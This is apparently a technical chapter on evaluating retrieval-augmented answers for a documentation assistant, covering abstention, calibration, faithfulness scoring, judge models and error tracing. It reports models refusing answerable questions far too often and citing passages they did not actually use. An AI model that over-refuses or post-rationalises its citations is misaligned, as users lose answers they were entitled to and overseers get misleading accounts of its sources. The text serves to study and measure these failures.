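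| Abstain if the risk is above | Answered | Coverage | Right | Accuracy of the answers |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| No limit | 200 | 100% | 140 | 70% |
| 40% | 160 | 80% | 128 | 80% |
| 20% | 100 | 50% | 90 | 90% |

The strictest setting gives the most reliable answers, but it also withholds 50 correct ones. The choice of setting depends on c, the penalty for a wrong answer in the earlier scoring. Answering is worthwhile only while the risk of error is below 1 / (1 + c), which is about 29% when c is 2.5.

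In the study, adding the sufficiency label usually worked better than relying on the model's confidence alone. On HotpotQA, it raised the accuracy of Gemini 1.5 Pro's answers by more than 5% when the model answered about 70% of the questions. It raised Gemma 27B's accuracy by over 10% at the strictest settings. But on Musique, whose questions each combine several facts, Gemma was right only 18.4% of the time. There, the label had zero weight in the regression.

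The label also doesn't show whether a passage is true. If the prompt contains "The default timeout in version 3 is 30 seconds", the context counts as sufficient and the estimated risk goes down, even if that statement is false. If the model is also confident, the case would fall in the 10% row of the invented table.

A related method, *SURE-RAG* (2026), checks a draft answer against the passages and labels it supported, refuted or insufficient before the system decides whether to answer. It would still label the answer "30 seconds" as supported if a passage falsely gave that figure.

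### Whether a model's confidence means anything

A model is well calibrated if its stated confidence matches how often it is right. For example, about 90% of the answers it gives with 90% confidence should be correct. Expected calibration error (ECE) measures the mismatch. The evaluator sorts answers by confidence into groups, usually ten, and calculates the gap between average confidence and accuracy in each group. The ECE is the average gap, weighted by the number of answers in each group.

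Suppose a model gives 100 answers at only two levels of confidence:

| Stated confidence | Answers | Right | Accuracy | Gap |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 90% | 60 | 36 | 60% | 0.30 |
| 70% | 40 | 26 | 65% | 0.05 |

```
ECE = (60/100 × 0.30) + (40/100 × 0.05) = 0.20
```

Liu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *NOVA*, measured this error for four models with 7 or 8 billion parameters. With three Wikipedia passages from BM25 in the prompt, each model's average ECE across four question sets was between 0.41 and 0.55. With embedding retrieval, the averages were slightly higher, between 0.42 and 0.58. The researchers cite earlier work that treats an ECE above 0.25 as unsatisfactory.

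To find the cause, two of the models were given one gold passage and two passages of another kind. Passages that supported a wrong answer increased the calibration error most. With these passages, the models' average confidence hardly changed, even though the prompt contained contradictory answers. Unhelpful passages, including ones on unrelated subjects, made the models more confident. Two pages about billing could therefore raise a model's confidence in its answer to the timeout question.

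A confidence threshold can still be useful when calibration error is high. If a model's stated confidence is always 20 points too high, the builder can raise the minimum confidence by 20 points. But a threshold requires right answers to have higher confidence than wrong ones. Liu and colleagues measured this as the probability that a randomly chosen right answer has higher confidence than a randomly chosen wrong one, where 0.5 is no better than chance. With BM25, the four models averaged 0.57 to 0.68, so their stated confidence was a weak basis for deciding when to abstain.

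The researchers then trained each model on about 2,000 examples in which it judged the passages before giving an answer and a confidence level. In tests with deliberately noisy passages, this substantially reduced the average ECE, from 0.37–0.44 to 0.26–0.34, but all four models remained above 0.25.

The model is trained to fall back on what it has already learned when passages contradict each other. This could cause trouble for documentation, because the model may have learned nothing about a private product and may reproduce the version 2 default for a public one. A documentation assistant should report the conflict to the user instead.

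### Missing evidence and misleading evidence

Setiawan (2026), in *Prompt-Based Abstention Fails Under Misleading Context*, separated two situations in which a model should abstain. The paper introduces GRAB-RAG, a test built from 1,000 questions from Natural Questions and HotpotQA. It gives each question five passages under up to four conditions:

| Condition | Passages | Desired response |
| --- | --- | --- |
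| Supportive | Gold passages only | Answer |
| Degraded | Three gold, two without the answer | Answer |
| Missing | Five without the answer | Abstain |
| Misleading | One altered to support a wrong answer, four without the answer | Abstain |

Most questions have only one or two gold passages, so the test repeats them to fill the places. For the misleading condition, a program replaced the right answer in a gold passage with a wrong one of the same type. For example, it changed "Tami Lynn" to "Anne Archer" in a passage about who sang a song. The program could do this cleanly for 532 questions.

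Setiawan tested three models with 3.8 to 8 billion parameters under five policies. The last column shows how many right answers each policy lost when the passages were supportive. It covers only questions a model answered correctly under the second policy, so the second policy's loss is zero by definition.

| Policy | Answered when evidence was misleading | Right answers lost |
| --- | --- | --- |
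| No mention of abstaining | 58.2% | 0.2% |
| Abstain if the context is not enough | 41.6% | 0% |
| Reason about the context first, then decide | 37.8% | 5.3% |
| Compare with the closed-book answer | 13.3% | 49.8% |
| Check the passages against the closed-book answer | 14.0% | 31.0% |

With the simple instruction, no model answered more than 1% of the questions when evidence was missing. When one passage was misleading, the same models answered between 13.6% and 74.3% of the questions, depending on the model and the question set. About 63% of these answers repeated the planted error, and only 3% were right.

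The instruction failed because the altered passage contained enough information for an answer, so it gave the model no reason to abstain. Asking the model to reason first about whether the passage was sufficient made little difference for the same reason. The instruction in MISLEADQA failed in the same way with false passages.

### Checking against the closed-book answer

Under the fourth policy, the program runs the model on the same question twice, once with the passages and once without them (closed-book). If the model abstains or reports less than 50% confidence in the closed-book run, the program keeps the answer from the passages. Otherwise, it compares the words of the two answers. If the words mostly match, it keeps the answer from the passages, and if they don't, it abstains.

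For the timeout question, the check could have these results:

| Closed-book answer | Answer from the passages | Result |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 5 seconds | 30 seconds | Abstains, avoiding an error |
| 30 seconds | 30 seconds | Gives the wrong answer |
| None | 30 seconds | Gives the wrong answer |
| 30 seconds | 5,000 milliseconds | Abstains, losing a right answer |
| 5 seconds | 5,000 milliseconds | Abstains, losing a right answer |

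In the second case, the model's memory and the passage contain the same error, so the program finds no conflict. The check treats the closed-book answer as independent evidence, but the answer and the passage may have a common source. A model could have learned "30 seconds" from the version 2 manual, and a writer could have copied the same value into a draft for version 3. Shared errors may therefore be more common in documentation than in GRAB-RAG, where a program created the wrong answers by picking names from a list and shifting dates or numbers.

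In the misleading condition, the check probably worked mostly by comparing one wrong answer with another, since the models answered only 12% of these questions correctly without passages. The check did almost nothing when a model had no closed-book answer. Phi-4-mini abstained on 95% of the HotpotQA questions without passages, and the check lowered its rate of misleading answers only from 13.6% to 13.0%.

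Comparing words also causes errors. The program treats "5 seconds" and "5,000 milliseconds" as contradictory because they have no words in common. But it would count "The default timeout in version 3 is 5 seconds" and "The default timeout in version 3 is 30 seconds" as agreeing, because their overlap score is 0.875, above the paper's limit of 0.8. A builder who tries this check should extract the values and convert them to the same unit before comparing them.

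The fifth policy uses a separate model to look for a passage that contradicts the closed-book answer. It kept more right answers than the fourth, but it also misses errors that appear in both the closed-book answer and the passage. Setiawan presents both checks as ways to study the problem, not as finished safeguards. A documentation team would do better to check answers against a source that is unlikely to share the error, such as the default set in version 3's source code.

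### When the text almost contains the answer

Small models do not always abstain when evidence is missing. Chen, Hua and Xiao (2026), in *Relevance Is Not Sufficient Evidence*, told 12 models to reply "unanswerable" if the documents lacked the answer. The models answered between 40.0% and 99.3% of the 300 questions for which the text was insufficient.

Setiawan's results probably differ from GRAB-RAG's because the passages came closer to containing an answer. Setiawan removed every gold passage, but in many cases the remaining passages still had most of the necessary information. One question asks when the director of the film *Parasite* was born, and the passages name the director and mention an award but leave out the date of birth. Similarly, a documentation search for the version 3 default timeout could return the version 2 value and a release note reading "Version 3 shortens the default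 timeout", but not the new value.

The response format may also have mattered. Setiawan's program forced every reply to begin with a choice between "answer" and "abstain", while the other test asked for one fixed word in an otherwise free reply. Model size explains less, since the 14- and 32-billion-parameter versions of Qwen3 answered 40.7% and 48.7% of the insufficient cases.

Chen and colleagues also built a small program that judges sufficiency before the model writes anything. Given a sufficient and an insufficient version of the same case, it scored the sufficient one higher 83.7% of the time on average, compared with 78.4% for a frontier model asked the same question. It takes under 40 milliseconds per question, so it is practical to run before every answer. But it also judges only sufficiency, so it would accept a passage that is complete but false.

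### Larger and newer models

GRAB-RAG and NOVA tested only small models. *RefusalBench* (Muhamed, Ribeiro and colleagues, 2025) tested more than 30 models, including the strongest available in mid-2025. It took questions that leading models could answer and introduced problems such as contradictions, missing facts and false assumptions. Some changes were slight enough that a model should still have answered.

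To score, a model had to abstain and choose the correct one of six reason codes. Claude Sonnet 4 scored highest with a single document, at 73.0%, but fell to 36.1% with several documents, where DeepSeek-R1 scored highest at 47.4%. These scores understate how often the models abstained, because an abstention with the wrong code counted as a failure. A user who asks for a timeout value may not care whether the model calls the evidence "missing" or "ambiguous".

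GPT-4o failed to abstain in only 4.3% of the single-document cases where it should have, but it also refused more than 60% of the questions it should have answered. Letting Claude Sonnet 4 reason for longer improved its abstentions by less than one percentage point. The models were also overconfident. More than 73% of responses had the highest possible confidence, although only 40% to 69% were right.

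Models differ in how readily they abstain. In *LIT-RAGBench* (2026), Claude Sonnet 4 wrongly abstained on 25.9% of answerable questions, compared with 6.5% for GPT-5 and 4.6% for Gemini 2.5 Pro. But Claude Sonnet 4 also detected every contradiction between sources and abstained, while many models relied on one source without checking the other.

Thakur and colleagues found no significant link between how often a model correctly abstained and its size or release date, although larger models answered more accurately. With one search and no extended reasoning, Gemma 4 31B correctly abstained on 83.3% of the unanswerable questions, Qwen3.5 27B on 36.0% and Qwen3-Next on 13.0%. Gemini 3 Flash scored 71.3%.

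*Arctic Questions, Missing Answers* (2026) reports results for eight models, including some of the strongest recent ones. ChatGPT Astra abstained on 63.0% of questions even when the right answer was among the choices. Replacing the right answer with a wrong one raised its abstention rate by only 11.1 percentage points, the largest change among the eight. Claude Fable 5.1's rate changed by 10.8 points, and the changes for the other six could have been due to chance. Choosing from listed answers differs from judging retrieved passages, but the result shows that a model can abstain often without its abstentions depending much on whether the right answer is present.

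### Writing the instruction

The instruction in the first example prompt, "If they do not contain the answer, reply that you cannot answer", is a reasonable start. For versioned documentation, the builder can make it more specific:

```
Give a value only if a passage states it for the version in the question.
If no passage does, say which version or fact is missing.
If passages for that version disagree, report each value and its source.
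If you can answer only part of the question, answer that part
and say what is missing.
Do not claim that a setting does not exist just because
no passage mentions it.
```

The first rule addresses out-of-scope passages, and the last addresses premise denials. The rule about disagreement is useful because a model can choose one of two conflicting sources and give the same answer each time. In *Hallucination as Output-Boundary Misclassification*, Hintsanen (2026) tested a program that blocked an answer if it was poorly grounded in the text or changed when the model answered the question again. When two sources conflicted, GPT-4o still gave an unsupported answer in seven of ten cases. An instruction to abstain prevented all ten errors, but it also made the model abstain on one of ten questions it could have answered. These samples are too small to predict how often either method would work in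 practice.

The rule about partial answers covers questions such as "What is the default timeout in version 3, and why did it change?" The documentation may give the value but not the reason. *When the Knowledge Runs Out* (2026) points out that most tests score the answer as a whole, even though the model should answer some parts of such a question and abstain on others.

To test an instruction, the team needs answerable questions as well as ones with missing and misleading evidence. Otherwise a model that abstains too often will look excellent. Thakur and colleagues tested Trust-Align 3B, which its developers had trained to abstain when documents lacked the answer. It correctly abstained on 89.3% of the unanswerable questions, up from 35.7% before that training, but attempted only 43.6% of the answerable ones.

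For the timeout example, the team could extend the earlier test of version 2 and version 3 passages with a version 3 page altered to give the old value. If the model abstains when given only the version 2 page but answers "30 seconds" from the altered page, it is following the instruction correctly, and adding more about missing information to the instruction is unlikely to help.

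## Measuring faithfulness to the retrieved text

A faithfulness check compares the answer only with the retrieved text. A model that receives only the version 2 page and answers "30 seconds" therefore passes, although the answer is wrong for version 3. The check needs no reference answer, so a team can run it on live questions, but it cannot detect an error in the retrieved text.

### Scoring an answer claim by claim

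A person or a program splits the answer into single claims, compares each one with the retrieved passages, and labels it supported, contradicted or not mentioned. The faithfulness score is the fraction of claims labeled supported.

Suppose the prompt for the timeout question contained these passages:

```
Passage A (Configuration guide, version 2):
The default timeout is 30 seconds.

Passage B (Configuration guide, version 3):
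The default timeout is 5,000 milliseconds. Set it in the
configuration file, in milliseconds. The client reads the
file when it starts. A value of 0 turns the timeout off.
```

The model's answer makes eight claims:

| Claim | Label |
| --- | --- |
| 1. The default timeout in version 3 is 5,000 milliseconds. | Supported |
| 2. The default timeout in version 2 was 30 seconds. | Supported |
| 3. The version 3 default is shorter than the version 2 default. | Supported |
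| 4. Users set the version 3 timeout in the configuration file. | Supported |
| 5. The version 3 setting is in milliseconds. | Supported |
| 6. The version 3 client reads the setting when it starts. | Supported |
| 7. In version 3, a value of 0 makes the client give up at once. | Contradicted |
| 8. The default changed because users complained of slow failures. | Not mentioned |

The score is 6/8, or 0.75, with the last two claims counted as the same kind of error. Claim 7 contradicts text in the prompt, so the model misread or ignored that text. Claim 8 is not mentioned in the prompt, but it may come from the model's training and could be true. A report should therefore count contradicted and unmentioned claims separately.

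Each claim has to make sense on its own. If the answer says "It was 30 seconds in version 2", the evaluator needs to replace "It" with "The default timeout" and keep the version number.

The score also depends on how finely the evaluator splits the answer. Combining claims 4 and 5 would lower it to 5/7, or 0.71. Adding eight trivial but supported claims would raise it to 14/16, or 0.88, with the same two errors. Reporting the number of unsupported claims per answer makes this padding visible.

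FACTS Grounding, a public test from Google, counts an answer as accurate only if the prompt supports every claim that needs support (Jacovi, Wang and colleagues, 2025, *The FACTS Grounding Leaderboard*). The eight-claim answer would fail under this stricter rule. Even if 95% of a model's claims had support and the errors fell at random, only 66% of its eight-claim answers would pass, so scores under this rule look much lower than claim-level scores.

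FACTS Grounding also fails answers that do not address the request. Without that rule, a model could score well by writing "The version 3 guide gives the default timeout", which is faithful to the text but does not tell the user what the timeout is. An abstention contains no claims about the product, so evaluators should count abstentions separately.

### Faithful answers that are wrong

The answer "The default timeout is 30 seconds" scores 1.0 against the version 2 page, even if the user asked about version 3.

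Part of the problem is that short answers leave out words that the question supplies. Wallat, Heuss and colleagues (2024), in *Correctness is not Faithfulness in RAG Attributions*, distinguish a statement from its underlying claim. In an answer about penguins, for example, the single word "tallest" can stand for the claim that the emperor penguin is the tallest in the world. For the timeout question, writing out the full claim can change the result:

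| Claim to check | Passage | Label |
| --- | --- | --- |
| The default timeout is 30 seconds. | Version 2 page | Supported |
| The default timeout in version 3 is 30 seconds. | Version 2 page, with its version label | Not mentioned |
| The default timeout in version 3 is 30 seconds. | Version 2 page, without its version label | Unclear |
| The default timeout in version 3 is 30 seconds. | Uncorrected version 3 draft that gives 30 seconds | Supported |

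A checker that is given the question and the version labels can therefore catch some answers taken from the wrong version. It cannot catch the error in the last row, for the same reason that a false passage can count as sufficient context.

If a reference answer is available, the evaluator can score faithfulness and correctness separately. There are four possible combinations:

| Faithful? | Correct? | Example | What it suggests |
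| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Yes | Yes | "5,000 milliseconds", from the version 3 page | The search and the model both worked |
| Yes | No | "30 seconds", from the version 2 page | The search or the documentation supplied the wrong fact |
| No | Yes | "5,000 milliseconds", with only the version 2 page in the prompt | The model remembered or guessed the value |
| No | No | "10 seconds", with the version 3 page in the prompt | The model misread the passage or invented a value |

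The third combination can look like success until the default changes again. The model may then still give the value it learned in training.

Automatic scoring of RAG answers claim by claim spread in 2023 and 2024. RAGAS, a toolkit by Es, James and colleagues, used a language model to split answers into claims and check them. Researchers could then test such checkers on RAGTruth, a set of almost 18,000 model-written answers in which people had marked the unsupported words. RAGChecker, by Ru, Qiu and colleagues, compared claims with both the passages and a reference answer, so it could distinguish a model that repeats a misleading passage from one that invents a fact.

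### People, entailment models and judge models

Human checkers need a clear rule for what counts as support. Many studies use the Attributable to Identified Sources (AIS) definition from Rashkin and colleagues' *Measuring Attribution in Natural Language Generation Models* (2023). The checker first makes sure the statement is understandable, then puts "According to the source" in front of it. The source supports the statement if a reader of the source would agree with the resulting sentence. For example, "According to the version 2 guide, the default timeout is 30 seconds" passes if the guide gives that value, even if the guide is wrong.

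An entailment model is a smaller language model trained to decide whether one text follows from another. Its usual labels are entailment, contradiction and neutral, which correspond to supported, contradicted and not mentioned. Entailment models need little enough compute to run on every answer, but Jacovi and colleagues note that specialised checkers often accept only short texts or cannot do the reasoning required. Checking the passages one at a time keeps the text short but would miss support for claim 3, which requires comparing passages A and B.

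A judge model can read all the passages at once and follow written instructions, such as "treat 5 seconds and 5,000 milliseconds as equal". It costs more to run, and its results can depend heavily on the prompt. When Jacovi and colleagues tried seven prompts with GPT-4o, the share of ungrounded answers it accepted ranged from 18% to 98%. With the prompt that gave 18%, it also rejected 39% of the grounded answers.

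### How well checkers agree with people

Judge models still miss many of the answers that people mark as ungrounded. Google updated its test in December 2025, when Cheng, Jacovi and colleagues (2025), in *The FACTS Leaderboard*, compared possible judges with human ratings of 320 answers. This table shows the judges chosen for each version of FACTS Grounding:

| Judge | Test version | Ungrounded answers caught | Grounded answers rejected |
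| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 1 | 44% | 5% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 1 | 55% | 11% |
| GPT-4o | 1 | 68% | 17% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 2 | 49% | 17% |
| GPT-5 | 2 | 68% | 27% |

The newer judges' scores understate their ability because the second set of answers was harder to judge. GPT-4o, with its original prompt, caught only 29% of the ungrounded answers in that set, and GPT-5 still missed about a third of them.

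Measuring the judges by accuracy would have hidden these errors. In the second set, 79% of the answers were grounded, so a judge that accepted every answer would have been 79% accurate, compared with 72% for GPT-5. Both teams instead chose judges by macro-F1, which weights the grounded and ungrounded classes equally, and each chosen judge scored about 65 out of 100.

The judges' mistakes also limit the scores models can achieve. If the two judges rejected good answers at the same rates on the leaderboard, a model whose answers were all grounded would score about 78%. Gemini 2.5 Pro had the highest score in December 2025, at 74.2%, so judging error may account for much of the gap between its score and 100%.

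The largest comparison with human judges is *Support Evaluation for the TREC 2024 RAG Track* (Thakur, Pradeep and colleagues, 2025), which covers almost 11,000 human judgements of answers from 45 system entries. The judges rated whether a cited passage gave full, partial or no support to the sentence citing it, and GPT-4o rated the same pairs.

When the human assessors worked alone, GPT-4o gave the same rating 56% of the time. Chance would produce about 34% agreement, given how often GPT-4o and the assessors used each rating. GPT-4o was more lenient, choosing "no support" for 18% of the pairs, compared with 35% for the assessors.

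Agreement rose to 72% when the assessors saw GPT-4o's rating before giving their own. This doesn't show that the ratings became more accurate, because the two groups rated different topics and the assessors may have deferred to the model.

The human ratings contained errors too. Another person rated 537 of the pairs on which GPT-4o and the assessors had disagreed. Among pairs that the assessors had rated alone, this person agreed with GPT-4o 51% of the time and with the original assessor 31%. Assessors sometimes missed a supporting statement in the middle of a passage. GPT-4o sometimes overlooked the end of a sentence or rated a passage as partial support because it was on the same theme. Errors based on a shared theme are a risk for versioned documentation, where the page for the wrong version is on the same theme as the right one.

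GPT-4o was better at ranking systems than at rating sentences. Its rankings had a Kendall correlation above 0.79 with the human rankings, so it put about nine in ten pairs of systems in the same order as the humans did. A judge that makes many small errors can still help in choosing between systems, as long as it makes similar errors on all of them.

Newer models check citations well in easy cases but much less well in hard ones. *Is this Citation on Point?* (2026) tested 14 configurations of leading models on this task. Recall, the share of target cases that a checker finds, was 93% to 100% on easy cases but 52% to 83% on hard ones. Gemini 3.1 Pro had a recall of 82.7% on hard cases with a false-positive rate of 11.9%. Claude Opus 4.6 had the lowest false-positive rate, 5.4%, but its recall on hard cases was 54.0%. Extended reasoning raised GPT-5.4's recall on hard cases from 64.0% to 82.0%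 with almost no change in false positives, so it is worth trying in a judge.

*FaithBench* (2025) reports accuracy near 50% for most automatic detectors. It used summaries chosen because popular detectors had disagreed on them. These are difficult cases, so detectors should do better on ordinary answers. A documentation team can build its own difficult set by pairing claims about version 3 with pages for version 2.

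### Citation precision and recall

If an answer cites its passages, the evaluator can also check each citation. Precision measures how well the citations support the sentences they are attached to. Recall measures how much of the whole answer the citations support. Thakur and colleagues score full support as 1, partial support as 0.5 and no support as 0.

Suppose the answer to the timeout question has three sentences:

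| Sentence | Citation | Points |
| --- | --- | --- |
| The default timeout in version 3 is 5,000 milliseconds, which suits most networks. | Passage B | 0.5 |
| It was 30 seconds in version 2. | Passage A | 1 |
| Restart the client after changing the setting. | None | 0 |

```
citation precision = (0.5 + 1) / 2 citations = 0.75
citation recall    = (0.5 + 1) / 3 sentences = 0.50
```

A missing citation lowers recall but leaves precision unchanged. In the TREC results, one system that used GPT-4o had a precision of 0.70 and a recall of 0.45, because about a third of its sentences had no citation.

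These scores covered only the first passage cited for each sentence, since checking up to 20 would have cost too much, so they can understate support when a sentence relies on two passages together. Wu, Ko and colleagues (2025), in *CFDA at TREC 2025 Retrieval-Augmented Generation Track (RAG)*, instead gave their judge model all of a sentence's cited passages together and asked for a rating from 1 to 5. This method suits comparing versions, but the score depends on which ratings count as support.

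Trivial citations can raise both measures. Wallat and colleagues describe an answer that cites several documents for the title of a novel, which was already in the question, but cites nothing for the fact the user asked about. For a documentation assistant, a separate check that the requested value has a citation is useful. A simple program can also confirm that every cited passage number was in the prompt.

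### Whether the model used the passage it cites

A model can cite a passage that supports its answer without having used that passage to produce it. For example, it could produce the version 3 default of 5,000 milliseconds from its training data, then cite passage B because it contains the same number. Wallat and colleagues call this post-rationalisation. By their definition, a citation is faithful only if the passage was in the prompt, supports the statement and had a causal effect on it.

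Some systems write the answer first and search for citations afterwards, so their citations cannot show how the model reached its answer. Wallat and colleagues therefore tested Command R+, a model trained to cite passages as it writes. For each question from Natural Questions, BM25 found 30 passages, and a reranker selected five for the prompt.

The researchers took short phrases that the model had cited, such as "Emperor penguin", and added them to the end of other passages. They then ran the question again. Among the answers that repeated the phrase, these are the shares that cited the altered passage for it:

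| Passage that received the phrase | Cited for the phrase |
| --- | --- |
| Random passage | 12% |
| Relevant passage that the model had not cited | 57% |
| Passage that the model had cited for something else | 55% |

The phrases averaged only two to four tokens and gave no facts by themselves, so the model seems to have chosen many citations by matching words. This is good evidence that the model's citations can be unreliable. The 57% applies only to passages altered to attract a citation, so it does not show that 57% of the model's ordinary citations are post-rationalised, although the paper's abstract suggests this. Some relevant passages with the phrase added may also support the statement, and the researchers did not examine the model's internal processing.

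A more direct test is to change the fact in the passage and see whether the answer changes too. Wallat and colleagues describe this as a condition that a faithful citation should meet, but they did not run it. For the timeout question, the evaluator could change 5,000 milliseconds to 7,000 in passage B:

| New answer | Likely explanation |
| --- | --- |
| "7,000 milliseconds", citing passage B | The model used the passage |
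| "5,000 milliseconds", citing passage B | The model relied on memory and added the citation |
| "5,000 milliseconds", citing another passage | Another passage still gives the old value |
| An abstention, or a report of conflicting values | The model noticed a conflict with another passage or with its memory |

The value that replaces the original fact should be plausible but unlikely to appear anywhere else. The evaluator has to change every copy of the fact in the prompt, including those in overlapping passages and release notes. As with the closed-book test, the evaluator should run the original prompt twice. The evaluator should keep the altered passages in a separate test index, where no user can retrieve them.

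If the team tries this on 60 settings and the answer changes to the new value for 48 of them, the model followed the text in 80% of the tests. Lewis and colleagues ran a similar test on a larger scale by swapping Wikipedia indexes from different years.

A high faithfulness rate is desirable only if the documentation is reliable, so a team should report it with the results of its tests on false passages.

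### FaithEval

Ming, Purushwalkam and colleagues (2025), in *FaithEval*, built a public test of how models respond to three kinds of faulty text. It has about 4,900 questions:

| Task | Questions | Faithful response | Equivalent for the timeout question |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Unanswerable | 2,400 | "Unknown" | Only the version 2 page |
| Inconsistent | 1,500 | "Conflict" | Two version 3 pages with different values |
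| Counterfactual | 1,000 | The false answer in the text | A page that contradicts what the model has learned |

A language model wrote most of the faulty text by editing passages from existing question sets. For the counterfactual task, it wrote new passages with false evidence about school science, such as one in which wood is magnetic. The models' prompt included an instruction to use only the text and, for the first two tasks, the word to use when the answer was missing or contradictory.

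The researchers tested 18 models released by September 2024. On the unanswerable task, accuracy was 14 to 68 percentage points lower than on the original passages. Phi-3-medium answered 75.8% of the original questions correctly but recognised 7.4% of the unanswerable ones. On the inconsistent task, the GPT-4 models averaged 89% and the Phi-3 models 6%.

On the counterfactual task, GPT-4o gave the answer in the text only 47.5% of the time, although it had answered 96.3% of the same science questions correctly without any text. The first figure counts false answers that match the text, while the second counts true answers. Together they show that GPT-4o often relied on its training when the text contradicted it. This is useful if the text is false, but not if it reports a new default.

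Telling Claude 3.5 Sonnet to report conflicts also lowered its accuracy on consistent text from 90% to 85%. Asking models to explain their reasoning step by step improved results on the first two tasks, but the best model still recognised only 71.8% of the unanswerable questions.

FaithEval is still used, though not always in full. *aiXamine* (2025), which describes a platform for testing model safety, includes all three tasks. *Thomson* (Chen, Parker and colleagues, 2026), an August 2026 report on a model from the information company Thomson Reuters, uses only the unanswerable and inconsistent tasks, which total 3,900 questions. Those two tasks are more useful for documentation than the third, because a high score on the third can mean that a model readily repeats falsehoods. FaithEval's original results are too old to guide the choice of a model in late 2026.

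*Emergent Unfaithfulness* (2026), a newer study, suggests that strong models can still have trouble reporting text that contradicts accepted facts. Claude Sonnet faithfully reported 99.0% of documents whose claims agreed with those facts, but only 66.7% of documents whose claims contradicted them. When it reasoned step by step, the figures fell to 42.4% and 10.3%. It often treated a source as a parody or a thought experiment instead of reporting its content. Step-by-step reasoning had helped in FaithEval, but those tasks required models to notice faulty text, while this one required them to report what the text claimed. A documentation team that turns on extended reasoning should therefore repeat the passage-altering test.

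### Correcting for an imperfect judge

Suppose a judge model flags 10% of an assistant's claims as unsupported. A comparison with hand-checked claims shows that it catches 80% of unsupported claims and clears 95% of supported ones. For 3,000 claims, the counts would be:

| | Judge flags | Judge clears | Total |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Unsupported | 160 | 40 | 200 |
| Supported | 140 | 2,660 | 2,800 |
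| Total | 300 | 2,700 | 3,000 |

The true rate of unsupported claims is 200 in 3,000, or about 6.7%. The judge's estimate is 10% because it misses only 40 unsupported claims but wrongly flags 140 supported ones, which make up almost half of its flags.

The evaluator can calculate the true rate directly. Lee, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations*, recommend a formula that Rogan and Gladen published in 1978 for medical screening tests:

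```
true rate = (flagged + cleared − 1) / (caught + cleared − 1)
          = (0.10 + 0.95 − 1) / (0.80 + 0.95 − 1)
          = 0.05 / 0.75
          = 6.7%
```

Here "flagged" is the share of all claims that the judge flags, "caught" is the share of unsupported claims it flags, and "cleared" is the share of supported claims it clears.

The result is sensitive to small errors in those rates. The corrected rate is 2.8% if the judge actually clears 92% of supported claims, and 9.1% if it clears 97%. The evaluator therefore needs enough hand-checked claims to estimate the judge's error rates precisely.

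Lee and colleagues also give a formula for the margin of error. The table applies it to this example and compares it with two other ways to use the same random sample of hand-checked claims, assuming that the judge has graded a very large number of claims:

| Method | 95% margin with 200 hand-checked claims | Claims needed for ±2 points |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Correct the judge's result with its error rates | ±4.3 points | About 940 |
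| Ignore the judge and use the hand-checked sample | ±3.5 points | About 600 |
| Weight the hand-checked results by the judge's labels | ±2.7 points | About 370 |

With 200 hand-checked claims, the correction gives a range of roughly 2% to 11%, which is too wide for most decisions. About 900 claims would narrow the range enough to be useful, but hand-checking alone would then be more precise. Hand-checking can also be more precise with real judges. Lee and colleagues tested seven judges on Chatbot Arena, a collection of human preferences between model answers, and the correction was less precise than hand-checking for all seven. On an easier set, GPT-4.1-mini was good enough as a judge for the correction to be the better choice.

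The third method uses the judge more efficiently. The evaluator finds the share of unsupported claims separately among the flagged and cleared claims in the sample, then weights the two shares by how common each label is:

```
0.10 × 53.3% + 0.90 × 1.5% = 6.7%
```

For a single evaluation, this is the best of the three. A team could start with 400 claims, drawn at random from different answers because errors in the same answer often occur together. With only 200, the sample would contain two or three unsupported claims that the judge had marked as supported, so even the ±2.7 margin would be a rough estimate.

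The weights do not carry over to a later evaluation if the true error rate has changed. Lee and colleagues show that the first method can still work then, provided that the judge's own error rates stay the same. That assumption is risky when the answers come from a different model.

In *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation*, Fiedler (2026) measures a judge's quality with Youden's J, the denominator of the correction formula. J is 0.75 in the timeout example, and a J of zero means the judge's labels contain no information. When Mistral Large judged answers to biology questions, J was 0.38 for one model's answers and 0.09 for another's. In one comparison, using the same correction for both models made the better model appear worse with high confidence.

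The same could happen when comparing two search methods. Suppose 6.7% of the claims are unsupported with either BM25 or embedding retrieval, but the judge clears only 90% of the supported claims in the embedding system's answers, perhaps because those answers paraphrase more. The judge then flags 14.7% of that system's claims. If the team corrects this figure using the judge's error rates on BM25 answers, it gets 12.9%, almost twice the true rate. To avoid this, the team needs to hand-check a separate sample of claims from each system.

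## Tracing a wrong answer to its cause and correcting it

When an assistant wrongly tells a version 3 user that the default timeout is 30 seconds, an accuracy or faithfulness score can record the error but not its cause. The search may have missed the version 3 page, the model may have misused it, or the page itself may be wrong. Rerunning the question with different passages in the prompt usually reveals which of these happened.

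### Running the failed question four ways

The first step is to check that the answer is wrong. *Doctor-RAG* (2026) describes a method for repairing failed answers that starts by checking whether the answer means the same as the reference but takes a different form. For example, "5 seconds" would fail an exact match with "5,000 milliseconds" but would need no repair.

Someone who knows the product then looks for the gold passage. This person should browse the documentation directly, because the assistant's own search may miss the same page again. The team then runs the question four times with the same model, settings and instructions, changing only the passages:

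1. No passages.
2. The passages that the search returned when the error occurred, which the system has to have logged.
3. The gold passage alone.
4. The gold passage with the distractor, meaning the retrieved passage that supports the wrong answer.

Each of five causes produces its own pattern:

| Cause | No passages | Retrieved passages | Gold passage alone | Gold passage with distractor |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
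| The documentation lacks the answer | Any answer | Wrong | No such passage | No such passage |
| The search missed the answer | Any answer | Wrong, gold passage absent | Right | Usually right |
| The model ignored the passage | Often the same wrong answer | Wrong, gold passage present | Wrong, and contradicts the passage | Wrong |
| The model preferred a distractor | Any answer | Wrong, gold passage present | Right | Wrong |
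| The documentation is wrong | Any answer | Wrong | Wrong, and matches the passage | Wrong |

In the last row, the "gold passage" is the one that should contain the right answer. Nobody can tell from the four runs that it is false, so someone has to check it against another source, such as the source code for version 3.

With k set to 1, the timeout question might give these results:

| Passages in the prompt | Answer |
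| --- | --- |
| None | 30 seconds |
| Version 2 page, as retrieved | 30 seconds |
| Version 3 page | 5,000 milliseconds |
| Both pages | 5,000 milliseconds |

The search is at fault here, and the model would answer correctly if it received the version 3 page. If the answer with both pages had been "30 seconds", there would be a second fault, and raising k to 2 would add the version 3 page to the prompt without correcting the answer.

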